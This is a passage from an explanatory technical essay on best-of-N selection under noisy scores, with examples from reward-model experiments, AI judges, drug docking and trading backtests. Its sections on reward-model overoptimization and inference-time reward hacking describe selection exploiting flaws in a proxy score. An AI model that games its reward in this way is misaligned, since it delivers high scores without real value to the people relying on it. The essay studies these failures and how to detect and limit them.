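They still found strong concentration when they counted actual ideas. Of the 750 metaphors about time they collected from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, the variety was equivalent to 1.9 equally common comparisons. They also point out that nobody has a matched set of human answers, and that the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time.

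Longer texts show similar patterns. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human-written essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. According to *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), AI-written stories reuse plot elements even when their wording differs.

### Smaller differences to select from

True values can share a part too. If every page from one model uses the same dull layout, the layout lowers all their true values together, and selection can't fix that. Selection depends only on differences within the pool, so the earlier formulas for true gain and overestimate still hold if s and σ are the spreads within the pool. Similarity multiplies each spread by √(1 − correlation). The table shows the result for 1,000 candidates when s and σ would both equal 1 without similarity.

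| What the candidates share | True gain | Overestimate from selection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| True values and errors, both with correlation 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Errors only, with correlation 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| True values only, with correlation 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

Similarity that affects both equally makes the winner's score less inflated but the selection less useful. The bad case in the last row can easily happen. For example, a firm that tests 1,000 near-identical pages on separate visitors is selecting almost entirely on luck.

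A less varied pool can still produce an equally good or better winner if its candidates are better overall. In the study by Terwiesch and colleagues, AI-generated ideas were seven times more likely than human ones to rank in the top 10% by customers' intent to buy. The true gain leaves out this advantage because it measures improvement over the pool's own average.

### The error that every candidate shares

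The shared error stays in the winner's score and makes the overestimate harder to predict. For 1,000 equally good candidates whose errors have correlation ρ = 0.5, the overestimate averages 2.3σ, compared with 3.2σ for independent errors. But its standard deviation from pool to pool is about 0.75σ, compared with 0.35σ for independent errors.

A shared error caused by metric mismatch may not average to zero over many pools. Suppose a language model puts the fake countdown clock on all 1,000 web pages, which raises every purchase rate from 5% to 7% during the week of the test. With 500 visitors per page, chance pushes the top score to almost 11%. Comparing the pages can't reveal the clock's effect because the clock doesn't change their ranking. A firm that correctly adjusts for choosing the highest of 1,000 noisy scores will still forecast 7%, but the actual rate will be 5% or less once customers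 stop believing the clock.

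## Experiments that vary the number of language-model outputs

When a reward model selects from more answers to the same prompt, the true value of the selected answer usually rises at first. In several experiments, that value later fell while the selected answer's reward-model score kept rising.

Finding such a peak requires the true value of every candidate as well as its score, and people can't rate tens of thousands of answers to each prompt. Researchers therefore use a large reward model in place of human judgment and smaller reward models to select the answers.

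### A large reward model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this design at OpenAI. A "gold" model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a neural network learns) labeled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then ran best-of-N with the proxy's score as U and the gold model's score as the true value V. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters generated the answers.

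The true gain fitted a simple curve:

true gain = d(α − βd),

where d is a measure of how hard the proxy selects. It grows roughly like the square root of ln N. Here α and β are fitted constants, and this α is not the tail index. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing pools of up to 1,000 candidates, then checked it on pools of up to 60,000. This was a real prediction, which makes the fit more convincing than one found afterwards.

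The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because d grows slowly with N, the gain also falls slowly as N increases past the peak. The table shows what the formula implies if the peak comes at 100 candidates.

| N | d | True gain, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 41% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 86% |
| 100 | 1.9 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 92% |
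| 10,000 | 2.9 | 74% |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 56% |
| 5 million | 3.8 | 0% |

In this example, a developer who scores ten answers gets most of the available gain. Scoring 1,000 answers gives a slightly higher true value but costs 100 times as much.

The smooth curve is an average over many prompts, and the path for a single prompt can be erratic. Gao and colleagues show the winning answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, and its gold score was 0.48. From 100 to 1,000 candidates, the winner was an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The winner's proxy score never fell as the pool grew, rising from 0.23 for the sponge to 0.95 for the pothole.

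The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, a mistake that a person would not make. Such mistakes don't count as errors in the experiment, because the gold score is defined as the true value. Gao and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to human judgment, partly because reward models can be strongly correlated with one another.

### Distance from the base model

The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the distribution of outputs from what the language model writes without it. For best-of-N, the KL divergence depends only on N:

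KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The derivation uses each answer's percentile u in the proxy's ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

1. Without selection, every percentile is equally likely, so the density of u is 1.
2. The winner falls below u only if all N candidates do, which has probability u^N. The density of the winner's percentile is therefore N·u^(N−1).
3. The KL divergence is the winner's average value of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, which is ln N + (N − 1) ln u.
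4. For the winner, ln u averages −1/N, which gives the formula.

A pool of 1,000 has a KL divergence of 5.9, and a pool of 60,000 has one of 10.0.

The formula assumes that no two candidates tie. Ties are common when answers are short, and the formula then gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Suppose the answer that the proxy scores highest makes up 10% of what the language model writes. Selection can at most produce that answer every time, which gives a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3. The formula exceeds this limit when there are 27 or more candidates.

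Between 10 and 60,000 candidates, κ(N) stays between 1.30 and 1.35 times d. If errors are independent and normal, the true gain is proportional to κ(N), and therefore nearly proportional to d. The term αd in the fitted curve is thus roughly the gain expected from such errors, and the term −βd² is a loss that they would not produce.

But KL divergence is a poor way to compare different kinds of selection. Gao and colleagues also trained the language model on the proxy's score with reinforcement learning, and both the gain and the later loss occurred at a much larger KL divergence.

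### Proxy size and training data

With a better proxy, the peak gain is higher and occurs at a greater distance. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, α and β changed roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and β fell as proxies grew. If α stays the same, halving β doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs.

The amount of training data had a less regular effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped: training on 2,000 comparisons four times gave a test loss of 0.684, compared with 0.686 for training on them once and 0.655 for training on 8,000 different ones (random guessing gives 0.693). Above the threshold, more data improved results, but α and β didn't follow a clean trend.

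The size of the language model that writes the answers made less difference. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter model because its answers were better before selection. The true gain peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both models, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used newer and larger models to fill in the missing trend for training data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy they recorded the true gain at its best N.

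This peak gain grew in proportion to √(ln M), plus a constant, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation across ten training sizes, while a √M formula explained 80.3%. The results favor very slow growth over faster growth, but they don't establish its exact form. A ln M formula explained 99.0% for the same proxy, and slightly more than the √(ln M) formula when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √(ln M) fitted significantly better.

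Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gain. If true values are normal with standard deviation s, then

true gain ≤ s√(2 · min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL part limits even a chooser who knows every true value. At 1,000 candidates, it allows a gain of 3.44s, and perfect selection achieves 3.24s. The other part comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, about 2pM of them relevant to the prompt, and nobody can do better than to know which of those is best. More candidates help only until the data run out.

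The limit explains why the gain levels off but not why it falls. In the theory, the best proxy scores each answer at its expected true value given the labels, and selecting harder on such a proxy never lowers the expected true value. A fall therefore means that the trained proxy scored its top answers higher than the labels justified.

### One peak or several

Because best-of-N uses only the ranking of scores, everything about the winner's true value follows from one curve. Let v(u) be the average true value of answers at percentile u of the proxy's ranking. The winner's expected true value is then

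f(N) = ∫ v(u) · N u^(N−1) du,

taken over u from 0 to 1. Going from one candidate to two helps exactly when v(u) is positively correlated with u. As N grows without limit, f(N) approaches v(1), the average true value at the very top of the ranking.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that f(N) either only rises, only falls, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

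A small fault at the top of the ranking is enough to make the winner's expected true value rise and then fall as the pool grows. Suppose v(u) equals u up to the 95th percentile and then falls linearly to 0 at the top. The proxy ranks the bottom 95% of answers in the correct order, but the winner of a large pool nearly always comes from the top 5%. The winner's expected true value peaks at 0.72 with six candidates, is below the pool's average of 0.475 with 31, and is 0.19 with 100.

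The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose v(u) is 1 between the 50th and 70th percentiles and between the 97th and 99th, and 0 everywhere else. Then

f(N) = 0.7^N − 0.5^N + 0.99^N − 0.97^N.

It peaks at 0.28 with two candidates, falls to 0.19 with nine, and climbs to a second peak of 0.39 with 54. The proof applies a mathematical result about a fixed function to a function that changes with N. The conclusion holds when v(u) itself rises and then falls only once, a plausible shape for many proxies, but a proxy with two separate faults might produce two peaks.

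Khalaf and colleagues use the theorem to find the best number of candidates with a method they call HedgeTune. It requires a one-time set of answers with both proxy scores and true values, where the true values might come from a stronger reward model that is too expensive to use all the time. The method converts the proxy scores to percentiles and then finds the N that solves

∫ v(u) · (1 + N ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0.

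The left side is proportional to the rate at which f changes with N. The factor 1 + N ln u is positive only above the percentile e^(−1/N), which is about 0.90 for ten candidates and 0.99 for 100. Adding a candidate makes answers above that percentile more likely to be selected and answers below it less likely, and HedgeTune stops at the N where this no longer improves the average. Since there can be more than one solution, it is safer to calculate f(N) over a range of N and choose the N that gives the highest value, which takes very little compute once the answers have scores.

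To judge a pool of 1,000, the calibration needs the true values of enough answers in about the top 0.1% of the ranking. Khalaf and colleagues had 12,600 answers to each prompt, which gives about 13 such answers per prompt, or about 10,000 over 800 prompts. The 10,000 are plenty for choosing one N for all prompts, but 13 are too few for choosing a separate N for each.

One of the two tests of HedgeTune was controlled. A language model wrote 60,000 answers to one prompt, and the researchers reversed the relationship between proxy score and true value among the top-scoring answers. True value rose and then fell as N grew, and HedgeTune found the peak. Because the researchers built in the fall, this test shows that HedgeTune can find a peak but not how often one occurs with real proxies.

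For the more realistic test, the researchers trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by an established reward model, with either none or 25% of the labels wrong. They trained four proxies for each combination of dataset size and error rate, 32 in all. HedgeTune recovered the peak in cases where true value peaked and then fell. When a proxy's ranking conflicted with true value throughout, it was best not to select at all.

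### The ceiling on accuracy

When answers are either right or wrong, v(u) is the share of right answers at percentile u. As the developer adds candidates, the accuracy of best-of-N therefore approaches the share of right answers at the very top of the ranking. Ordinary accuracy figures don't measure this limit, which depends on how often wrong answers rank there.

Suppose half of all answers are right, a right answer has a true value of 1, and a wrong answer has a true value of 0. The scores are unbiased in each of these cases:

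| Errors | Accuracy as N grows without limit |
|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 for all answers | 100% |
| Exponential, shifted to average zero, standard deviation 1 for all answers | 73% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones | 0% |

With exponential errors, a right answer is e times as likely as a wrong one to reach any high score, so the odds stop improving at 2.7 to 1. In the last case, where wrong answers have the larger variance in scores, the share of right answers peaks at 69%, among answers that score 1.8. Most answers that score above 3.5 are wrong, and about one answer in 125 scores that high. Yano and colleagues found that wrong answers often had the larger variance, so this case is realistic. Dalal and colleagues also cite research by Agrawal and others, who showed that false positives by a model that scores reasoning steps limit how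 well best-of-N can perform.

Best-of-N can also lose a lot when the reward model's average error is small. Di, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove in *Best-of-Majority* that the worst-case loss can grow in proportion to ε√N, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error over typical outputs. Suppose that true values and scores lie between 0 and 1, and that one flawed answer makes up 1/N of the language model's outputs. Because this answer is so rare, the reward model can overrate it by ε√N without raising the root-mean-square error above ε. A pool of N candidates contains at least one copy of it about 63% of the time. With ε = 0.05, the overrating can reach 0.5 at 100 candidates and 1, the whole scale, at 400. A developer can't rule out this worst case by measuring the average error on ordinary outputs.

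### An AI judge choosing among four answers

Selection can also recover little of the possible gain in small pools. In a test on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different language models, an AI judge scored four answers to each prompt. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings, but choosing its top-scored answer captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over a random pick.

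The formulas for normal errors explain most of the shortfall. Perfect selection gains sκ(N), and selecting by score gains sκ(N) times the correlation between score and true value, so the share of the possible gain that selection captures equals the correlation for any N. The relevant correlation is the one among answers to the same prompt, which was only 0.27. Every answer to an easy prompt gets high marks from both the judge and the reference, which raises the overall correlation but doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt.

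Ties probably account for much of the gap between 27% and 21%. The judge gave coarse marks, and 67% of comparisons between two answers ended in a tie. When the same kind of judge compared two answers directly instead of marking each one separately, it captured 61% of the possible gain in best-of-2, up from 21%.

### Beam search with a noisy and a better scorer

Dalal and colleagues compared two scorers on the same search. They ran three language models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. At each reasoning step, a model kept one to four partial solutions and wrote that many continuations of each, so each choice was among 1, 4, 9 or 16 candidates.

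One scorer was perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to the language model that wrote it. The other was a process reward model, a separate model trained to estimate whether each step is correct. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Scorer | Language model | 1 candidate | 4 | 9 | 16 | Change from 1 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Qwen | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 | +0.1 |
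| Perplexity | Llama | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 | −5.4 |
| Perplexity | Mistral | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 | −3.9 |
| Process reward model | Qwen | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 | +3.4 |
| Process reward model | Llama | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 | +6.2 |
| Process reward model | Mistral | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 | +8.9 |

The contrast between the scorers is clear, but the losses under perplexity are uncertain. If the runs are independent, the two losses are about 1.5 and 1.2 standard errors from zero, and the three gains are each about two standard errors from zero. A subject-by-subject comparison would probably be more precise, because the standard errors include differences in difficulty between subjects.

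Dalal and colleagues explain the results with their formula for the limit on useful pool size, 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²), where Δ is how much better the right step is than the wrong ones. The limit is 2.6 candidates if Δ equals σ and 91 if Δ is three times σ. They didn't measure Δ or σ for either scorer. They inferred the limits, about two candidates for perplexity and at least 16 for the process reward model, from the results, so the experiment doesn't test the formula.

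The theory also doesn't predict the losses. If Δ equals σ, a pool of 16 is six times the limit, yet the right step still gets the top score 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. The chance of success falls from 55% with four candidates to 26% with 16 because the theory assumes that the pool contains exactly one right step, whatever its size, so every additional candidate is wrong. If each new candidate instead has the same chance of being right, adding candidates always raises the chance of choosing a right one, provided the errors are independent and normal with equal spread.

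If the losses for Llama and Mistral are real, the errors in the scores must depend on the quality of the solutions. This is plausible for perplexity, because a common mistake can be more predictable than an unusual but correct step. As evidence, Dalal and colleagues give 25 questions that a model got right with one candidate and wrong with 16, where the wrong solutions consistently had better perplexity scores than the right ones. This is weak evidence, because the larger search selects for good scores and would usually find a better-scoring solution whether it was right or wrong.

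Dalal and colleagues also examined 2,770 choices in biology. In 44% of them, the top two candidates' scores differed by less than 0.1. The researchers suggest checking such margins in a small trial before running a wider search. However, narrow margins alone would make the choice nearly random, which explains the lack of a gain better than it explains a loss.

### Light tails and a falling true value

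The falling curves are surprising because Kwa and colleagues measured mostly light-tailed scores, and independent normal errors can't make the curves fall. Gao and colleagues make the same argument about their own curves and conclude that the errors must violate the argument's assumptions.

They think the main cause is that strong selection picks answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in training, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher long after extra length stops helping. The longest answers then have large errors and low true value, so error and true value are related. This can happen even if the error has a light tail.

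Other possible explanations include a mixture of small and large errors, or heavier tails in the proxies that Gao and colleagues trained, for which they report no tail measurements. The true values are unlikely to be the cause. In Aouad and colleagues' study, gold scores for four sample prompts all leaned toward low values, so very good answers were rarer than in a normal distribution. The theory can also rule out a fall when true values aren't normally distributed.

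How far true value falls is more informative than whether it falls. Independent errors, however heavy-tailed, can't push the winner's expected true value below the pool's average. So if a proxy makes selection harmful from the start, as in the worst case that Khalaf and colleagues describe, its errors must depend on quality. For a proxy whose true gain peaks and then falls, researchers can check the true values of its very top-scoring answers from a large pool. If their average is below the pool's, heavy tails alone can't explain the fall.

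## Evidence from drug screening and trading strategies

Larger candidate pools have given drug researchers better molecules, but they have also filled the top of the rankings with molecules that the software scores too highly. In trading, larger pools make it easy to find a worthless strategy with an excellent past record. People in both fields could generate candidates at almost no cost before language models existed, and they can eventually find out how good their picks are.

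### How docking ranks molecules

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein and blocking the protein. A docking program estimates how well a virtual molecule fits. It places the molecule in the pocket in hundreds or thousands of orientations and many shapes, adds up the estimated attractions and repulsions for each, and keeps the best result as the score. A screen of 1.3 billion molecules against one protein took about 740,000 hours of computing, or two seconds per molecule. Researchers then choose a few dozen or a few hundred high-scoring molecules, have them made, and test in a laboratory whether they block the protein. The hit rate is the share that do.

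The docking score is U and the actual binding strength is V. Docking scores are rough estimates that often leave out part of the physics, according to *Ten quick tips to perform meaningful and reproducible molecular docking calculations*, so the error X can be large. Scores and laboratory results come in different units and can't be subtracted, so the hit rate is the usual measure of how well selection worked.

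Until 2016 researchers mostly docked the roughly 3.5 million molecules that suppliers had in stock. Suppliers then began to list molecules they had never made but could make to order. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (Mailhot, Holland and colleagues, 2026) puts the listed molecules at close to 100 billion, with more than 4 trillion available on demand. The number a laboratory can afford to test has grown far less. Inactive "decoys" have also proved harder to weed out than *Mega docking library poised to speed drug discovery* (2019) suggested. It reported, while the first billion-molecule library was in preparation, that a larger library would have better odds of eliminating them.

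### Larger libraries and better molecules

The best-studied case is AmpC, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* compares a screen of 1.7 billion molecules with an earlier one of 99 million, and Mailhot and colleagues later screened 13.2 billion. In the table, a hit is a molecule with an inhibition constant below 400 micromolar, which is a lenient cutoff because a lower constant means stronger binding.

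| Library | High scorers tested | Hits | Hit rate | Strongest inhibitor reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 million | 44 | 5 | 11% | 1.3 micromolar |
| 1.7 billion | 1,296 | 290 | 22% | 0.46 micromolar |
| 13.2 billion | 241 | 106 | 44% | 0.22 micromolar |

The detailed counts for the two smaller libraries come from *Virtual screening. Validated*, medchemash's blog summary of the 1.7-billion screen. The doubling from 11% to 22% is weaker evidence than it looks, because 44 tests measure a hit rate very imprecisely. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve. Picking 44 molecules from the larger screen as well gives stronger evidence, with 21 hits against 5 from the smaller screen. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) found that hit rates stabilized only when researchers tested several hundred molecules, so many published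 hit rates from small tests are poor measures of library quality.

The comparison between libraries of 1.7 billion and 13.2 billion molecules is better controlled, because the same group ran both screens with the same docking program. Mailhot and colleagues compared 187 tested molecules from each screen. Twenty-seven from the larger library had inhibition constants below 13 micromolar, compared with 11 from the smaller one, a difference unlikely to arise by chance.

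The result still depends partly on filters. Mailhot and colleagues set a cutoff at roughly the top one in 250,000, which about 50,000 molecules passed. After filtering, they picked 241 molecules from across that range rather than the 241 top scorers. They also docked only the 360 million molecules likely to carry a negative charge, because AmpC binds almost nothing else. The experiment therefore did not test simply taking the highest scores from 13.2 billion candidates.

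This group also knows AmpC unusually well, and Mailhot and colleagues caution that their method may work less well on other proteins. *The impact of compound library size on the performance of scoring functions* also found that larger libraries yielded more potent molecules. It tested this because the early demonstrations covered only two proteins and one docking tool.

Among the top-scoring molecules, score was only loosely related to true value. The 0.46-micromolar inhibitor from the 1.7-billion-molecule screen ranked 391st by score among the molecules tested, so a laboratory that tested only the 187 highest-scoring of them would have missed it.

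### Molecules that cheat the scoring function

Researchers who build these libraries measured how scores change with N. They docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three proteins, then drew 30 random subsets of each size, starting at 100,000 molecules. Above a million molecules, the scores of the top 5,000 improved by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in N. This suggests that the score distribution has an exponential tail rather than a normal one.

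The single best score improved faster than that, and its curve bent upward. The researchers found that the molecules responsible scored well because of gaps in the scoring function, not because they fit the protein especially well. Some were bent into strained shapes that a real molecule would resist, and the program did not penalize the strain. Others carried wrong electrical charges or had a hydrogen atom in the wrong place. In the screen of 1.3 billion molecules against one of the proteins, over 98% of the top 100 had the misplaced hydrogen. Such artifacts almost disappeared below rank 100,000.

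The earlier rare-fault example also applies to drug screening. Suppose one molecule in 100,000 is an artifact that outranks every genuine candidate, and a laboratory tests the 100 top-ranked molecules. A library of a million molecules contains 10 artifacts, which take up 10 of the 100 tests. A library of a billion contains 10,000, which take up all 100. Testing 100 molecules instead of one lets the library be about 100 times larger before artifacts fill every test, but they still will if the library keeps growing and the number of tests stays fixed.

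In three earlier screens, Mailhot and colleagues put the best hit rate at around the top one in 100,000 molecules. In their experience, artifacts start to appear above the top one in a million. That boundary is a share of the library, so the number of molecules beyond it grows with N:

| Library | Molecules above the top one in a million | Where the 100th-ranked molecule sits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | top one in 10,000 |
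| 100 million | 100 | top one in a million |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | top one in 10 million |
| 13.2 billion | 13,200 | top one in 132 million |

Once the library passes 100 million molecules, a laboratory that tests its top 100 is testing only molecules in the artifact zone. The expected true value at a given score, E[V | U = u], rises with the score, levels off, and then falls at the very highest scores, much as it does when a small group of candidates has far larger errors than the rest.

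Most inactive molecules that score well do so because of ordinary errors, not artifacts. The program somewhat overestimates their scores, and they are spread through the whole list of high scorers. Even without the artifacts, more than half of the 241 molecules from the largest AmpC screen were inactive at the lenient cutoff.

### Filtering out the artifacts

Running the docking program again does not help, because it makes the same mistake about the same molecule. Laboratories have to either pick from different ranks or use a different method.

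Picking lower down the list is the easier fix. In a billion-molecule screen, the top million scores may differ little from one another, so going below the first hundred loses little. One version takes 20 molecules from each of five bands: ranks 1 to 100, 101 to 1,000, and so on up to a million. In simulations of large libraries, this cut the share of artifacts among the 100 picks from 100% to between 25% and 50%. Many of the tests still go to artifacts, but the method doesn't require knowing what the artifacts look like, which is useful because they differ from protein to protein.

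The other approach scores the top molecules again with a slower method that makes different mistakes. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) tested it on the enzyme AmpC by making 128 high-ranking molecules, including 39 that the second method had flagged as probably ranking high because of scoring errors. None of the 39 blocked the enzyme, while 57% of the other 89 did. Deliberately including the flagged molecules made it possible to check whether the second method was right to reject them. With no hits among 39, the true hit rate for flagged molecules is probably below about 7%.

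Newer AI models do not yet rank the molecules on these shortlists better than docking does. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* examined 1,293 tested AmpC molecules, of which 247 were active. In a random pair of one active and one inactive molecule, the docking score favored the active one about 76% of the time. Boltz-2, which predicts both the structure and strength of binding, did so 68% of the time, and a confidence measure from AlphaFold 3 about 60% (random guessing would give 50%). *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*, an earlier version of the same work, found that docking and Boltz-2 tied at about 71% on a dopamine receptor. A weaker scorer could still be a useful filter if its errors are unrelated to those of docking, but these percentages do not measure whether they are.

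The laboratory test can also produce false positives, because some molecules clump into tiny particles that inhibit almost any enzyme. Mailhot and colleagues therefore ran every test with a detergent that breaks up clumps. They also checked ten of the strongest inhibitors by light scattering and found no particles.

Selection error can also enter before the screen begins, when researchers tune the docking program on molecules whose activity they already know. Stein, Yang and colleagues (2021) warn in *Property-Unmatched Decoys in Docking Benchmarks* that tuning only for performance on such a benchmark can create false confidence about new molecules. Here the candidates are the program's settings, and the benchmark score of the winning settings overstates how well they will perform on new molecules.

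### The best of many worthless trading strategies

A backtest applies a trading rule to past prices and calculates what it would have earned. The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk. It is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. U is the Sharpe ratio in the backtest, and V is the Sharpe ratio the strategy would have over the very long run.

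The size of the error depends almost entirely on how many years of prices the backtest covers. If yearly returns have standard deviation v, their average over T years has a standard error of v/√T. Dividing by v to get a Sharpe ratio leaves

σ ≈ 1/√T

for a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio is near zero. Four years of data give σ = 0.5. Switching from monthly to daily prices measures v more precisely but barely improves the estimate of the average return, so it hardly changes σ.

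Bailey and Lopez de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, point out that analysts can now backtest millions or even billions of strategies. (This Bailey is not the one who compared scientific measurements.) Their formula for the best Sharpe ratio to expect from N independent, worthless strategies is

expected best ≈ σ · [(1 − γ) · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))],

where γ ≈ 0.577 and e ≈ 2.718. It is another approximation to σκ(N), based on the Gumbel limit. One draw in N exceeds the first of the two Φ⁻¹ points and one in eN exceeds the second, and the expected maximum lies a share γ of the way between them.

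For 1,000 strategies, the two points are 3.09 and 3.38, which gives 0.423 × 3.09 + 0.577 × 3.38 = 3.26. With four years of data, the best backtest therefore has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.63, even though every strategy's true ratio is zero. A million strategies would give about 2.4.

The formula also gives the minimum length of a backtest. To keep the expected best annualized Sharpe ratio among N worthless strategies below 1, the backtest length T, in years, has to exceed κ(N)². That is about 2.4 years for 10 strategies, 10.5 years for 1,000 and 24 years for a million. A web firm can pay for more visitors when it wants to test more pages, but a trading firm cannot extend the market history it tests on in the same way.

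N is the number of strategies the analyst tried, including the discarded ones, so a reader who sees only the winning backtest cannot apply the formula. Many of those strategies are usually small variations on each other, which lowers the effective number. The deflated Sharpe ratio tests whether the winner's Sharpe ratio is more than luck, accounting for the trials, the length of the backtest and the shape of the returns, as *Deflated Sharpe ratio* on Kris Yotam's wiki describes.

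Combining several winners makes the problem worse. Suppose an analyst tests n unrelated trading signals and combines the best k in equal parts. Each of the k has a backtested ratio of at most about σ√(2 ln n), and the risks partly cancel, so the combined ratio is up to √k times larger:

√k · σ√(2 ln n) = σ√(2 ln(n^k)).

Combining the best k of n signals inflates the result roughly as much as picking the single best of n^k signals, though this approximation overstates the inflation at practical sizes. For the best 3 of 100, the combined ratio averages 3.8σ, which matches the best of about 8,500 signals rather than the best of a million. An analyst who reports only 100 candidates still greatly understates the search.

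### Strategies that hide their losses

The normal formula fails for strategies that earn small amounts steadily and occasionally lose a lot, such as selling insurance against a market crash. Suppose such a strategy gains 1% in most months but loses 49% in one month out of 50. Its average return is zero. A four-year backtest has a 38% chance of containing no crash, and if ordinary months vary by about 1%, a backtest without a crash shows a Sharpe ratio of about 3.5. A single strategy of this kind would then beat the luckiest of 1,000 ordinary ones by a wide margin. It is the equivalent of the strained molecule in a docking screen.

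Strategies with non-normal returns need not be so extreme to mislead. A presentation hosted by QWAFAFEW (2017), an association of quantitative investors, compares two funds with the same measured annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59, only one of which has normal returns. The standard error is 0.22 for that fund and 0.34 for the other. These errors must be for monthly ratios, since they correspond to probabilities of 98% and 91% that the true ratio is above zero. On an annual scale, they are about 0.8 and 1.2. Ranking by Sharpe ratio alone does not account for this difference and tends to put the less certain strategies on top.

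Some faults do show up in a backtest. Quantopian, a company that let the public write and test trading strategies, found that the most common ones were structural, such as trading in stocks that are hard to sell or putting too much money into a few positions. Unlike the backtested return, these properties generally stay the same on new data, so software could check them on past data as soon as someone finished writing the strategy.

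### Strategies written by language models

A language model can write thousands of trading rules in an afternoon, which raises the number of candidates, N, and introduces an error that older backtests did not have. If the model's training text covers the years in the backtest, it includes information about which companies prospered and when the market fell. A rule that favors those companies may then do well in the backtest without being useful for future trading. All the candidates from one model can share this advantage.

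Only prices from after the model's training data ends are free of this problem, and there are never many of them. With six months of such data, the standard error σ of a measured annual Sharpe ratio is about 1.4. The best of 10 worthless strategies would show a ratio of about 2.2, and the best of 1,000 about 4.6. Even a single strategy chosen beforehand needs about four years of data for a true ratio of 1 to be two standard errors above zero, and by then developers will probably have replaced the model that wrote it. A short test on new prices can expose a strategy that depended on remembered events, but it is nearly useless for choosing the best of many.

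### What each field can test before it commits

Docking errors are almost all metric mismatch, and backtest errors are largely sampling noise. This decides what kind of test helps.

| | Docking | Backtesting |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the measurement | Gives the same score and the same error | Needs new prices, which arrive only with time |
| Main source of error | Approximations and gaps in the scoring function | Luck in a short stretch of history |
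| Other errors | Wrong charges or structures in the library | Missing trading costs, rare crashes, knowledge of the outcome |
| Independent test | Make the molecule and measure its binding | Trade on later prices, first on paper or with little money |
| Limit on that test | Money for making and testing molecules | Years of waiting |

A laboratory can accurately measure the strength of each molecule it makes. Mailhot and colleagues estimate that their inhibition constants are accurate to about 20%, while the constants of the 106 hits typically differed from one another several-fold. If the measurement errors are roughly normal, picking the strongest of the 106 by these measurements overstates its strength by only about 4% on average.

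A fund that watches 106 strategies trade for one year is in a much worse position. The error in each one-year Sharpe ratio is about 1. If the true ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, the formulas for normal errors give the top strategy a true gain of about 0.6 and an overestimate of about 2.3. Testing on new prices removes the error from the original backtest, but choosing the best new result reintroduces most of a similar error.

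## What changes when candidates cost almost nothing

At $10 per million output tokens, a language model can write 10,000 web-page texts of 500 tokens each for $50. Finding the one that sells best can take more than a billion visitors. A price ten times higher would make little difference, because the firm's scarce resource is visitors.

The visitor count comes from a standard rule for live tests. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, give the number of users needed for each version. For a purchase rate p it is

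n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / δ²,

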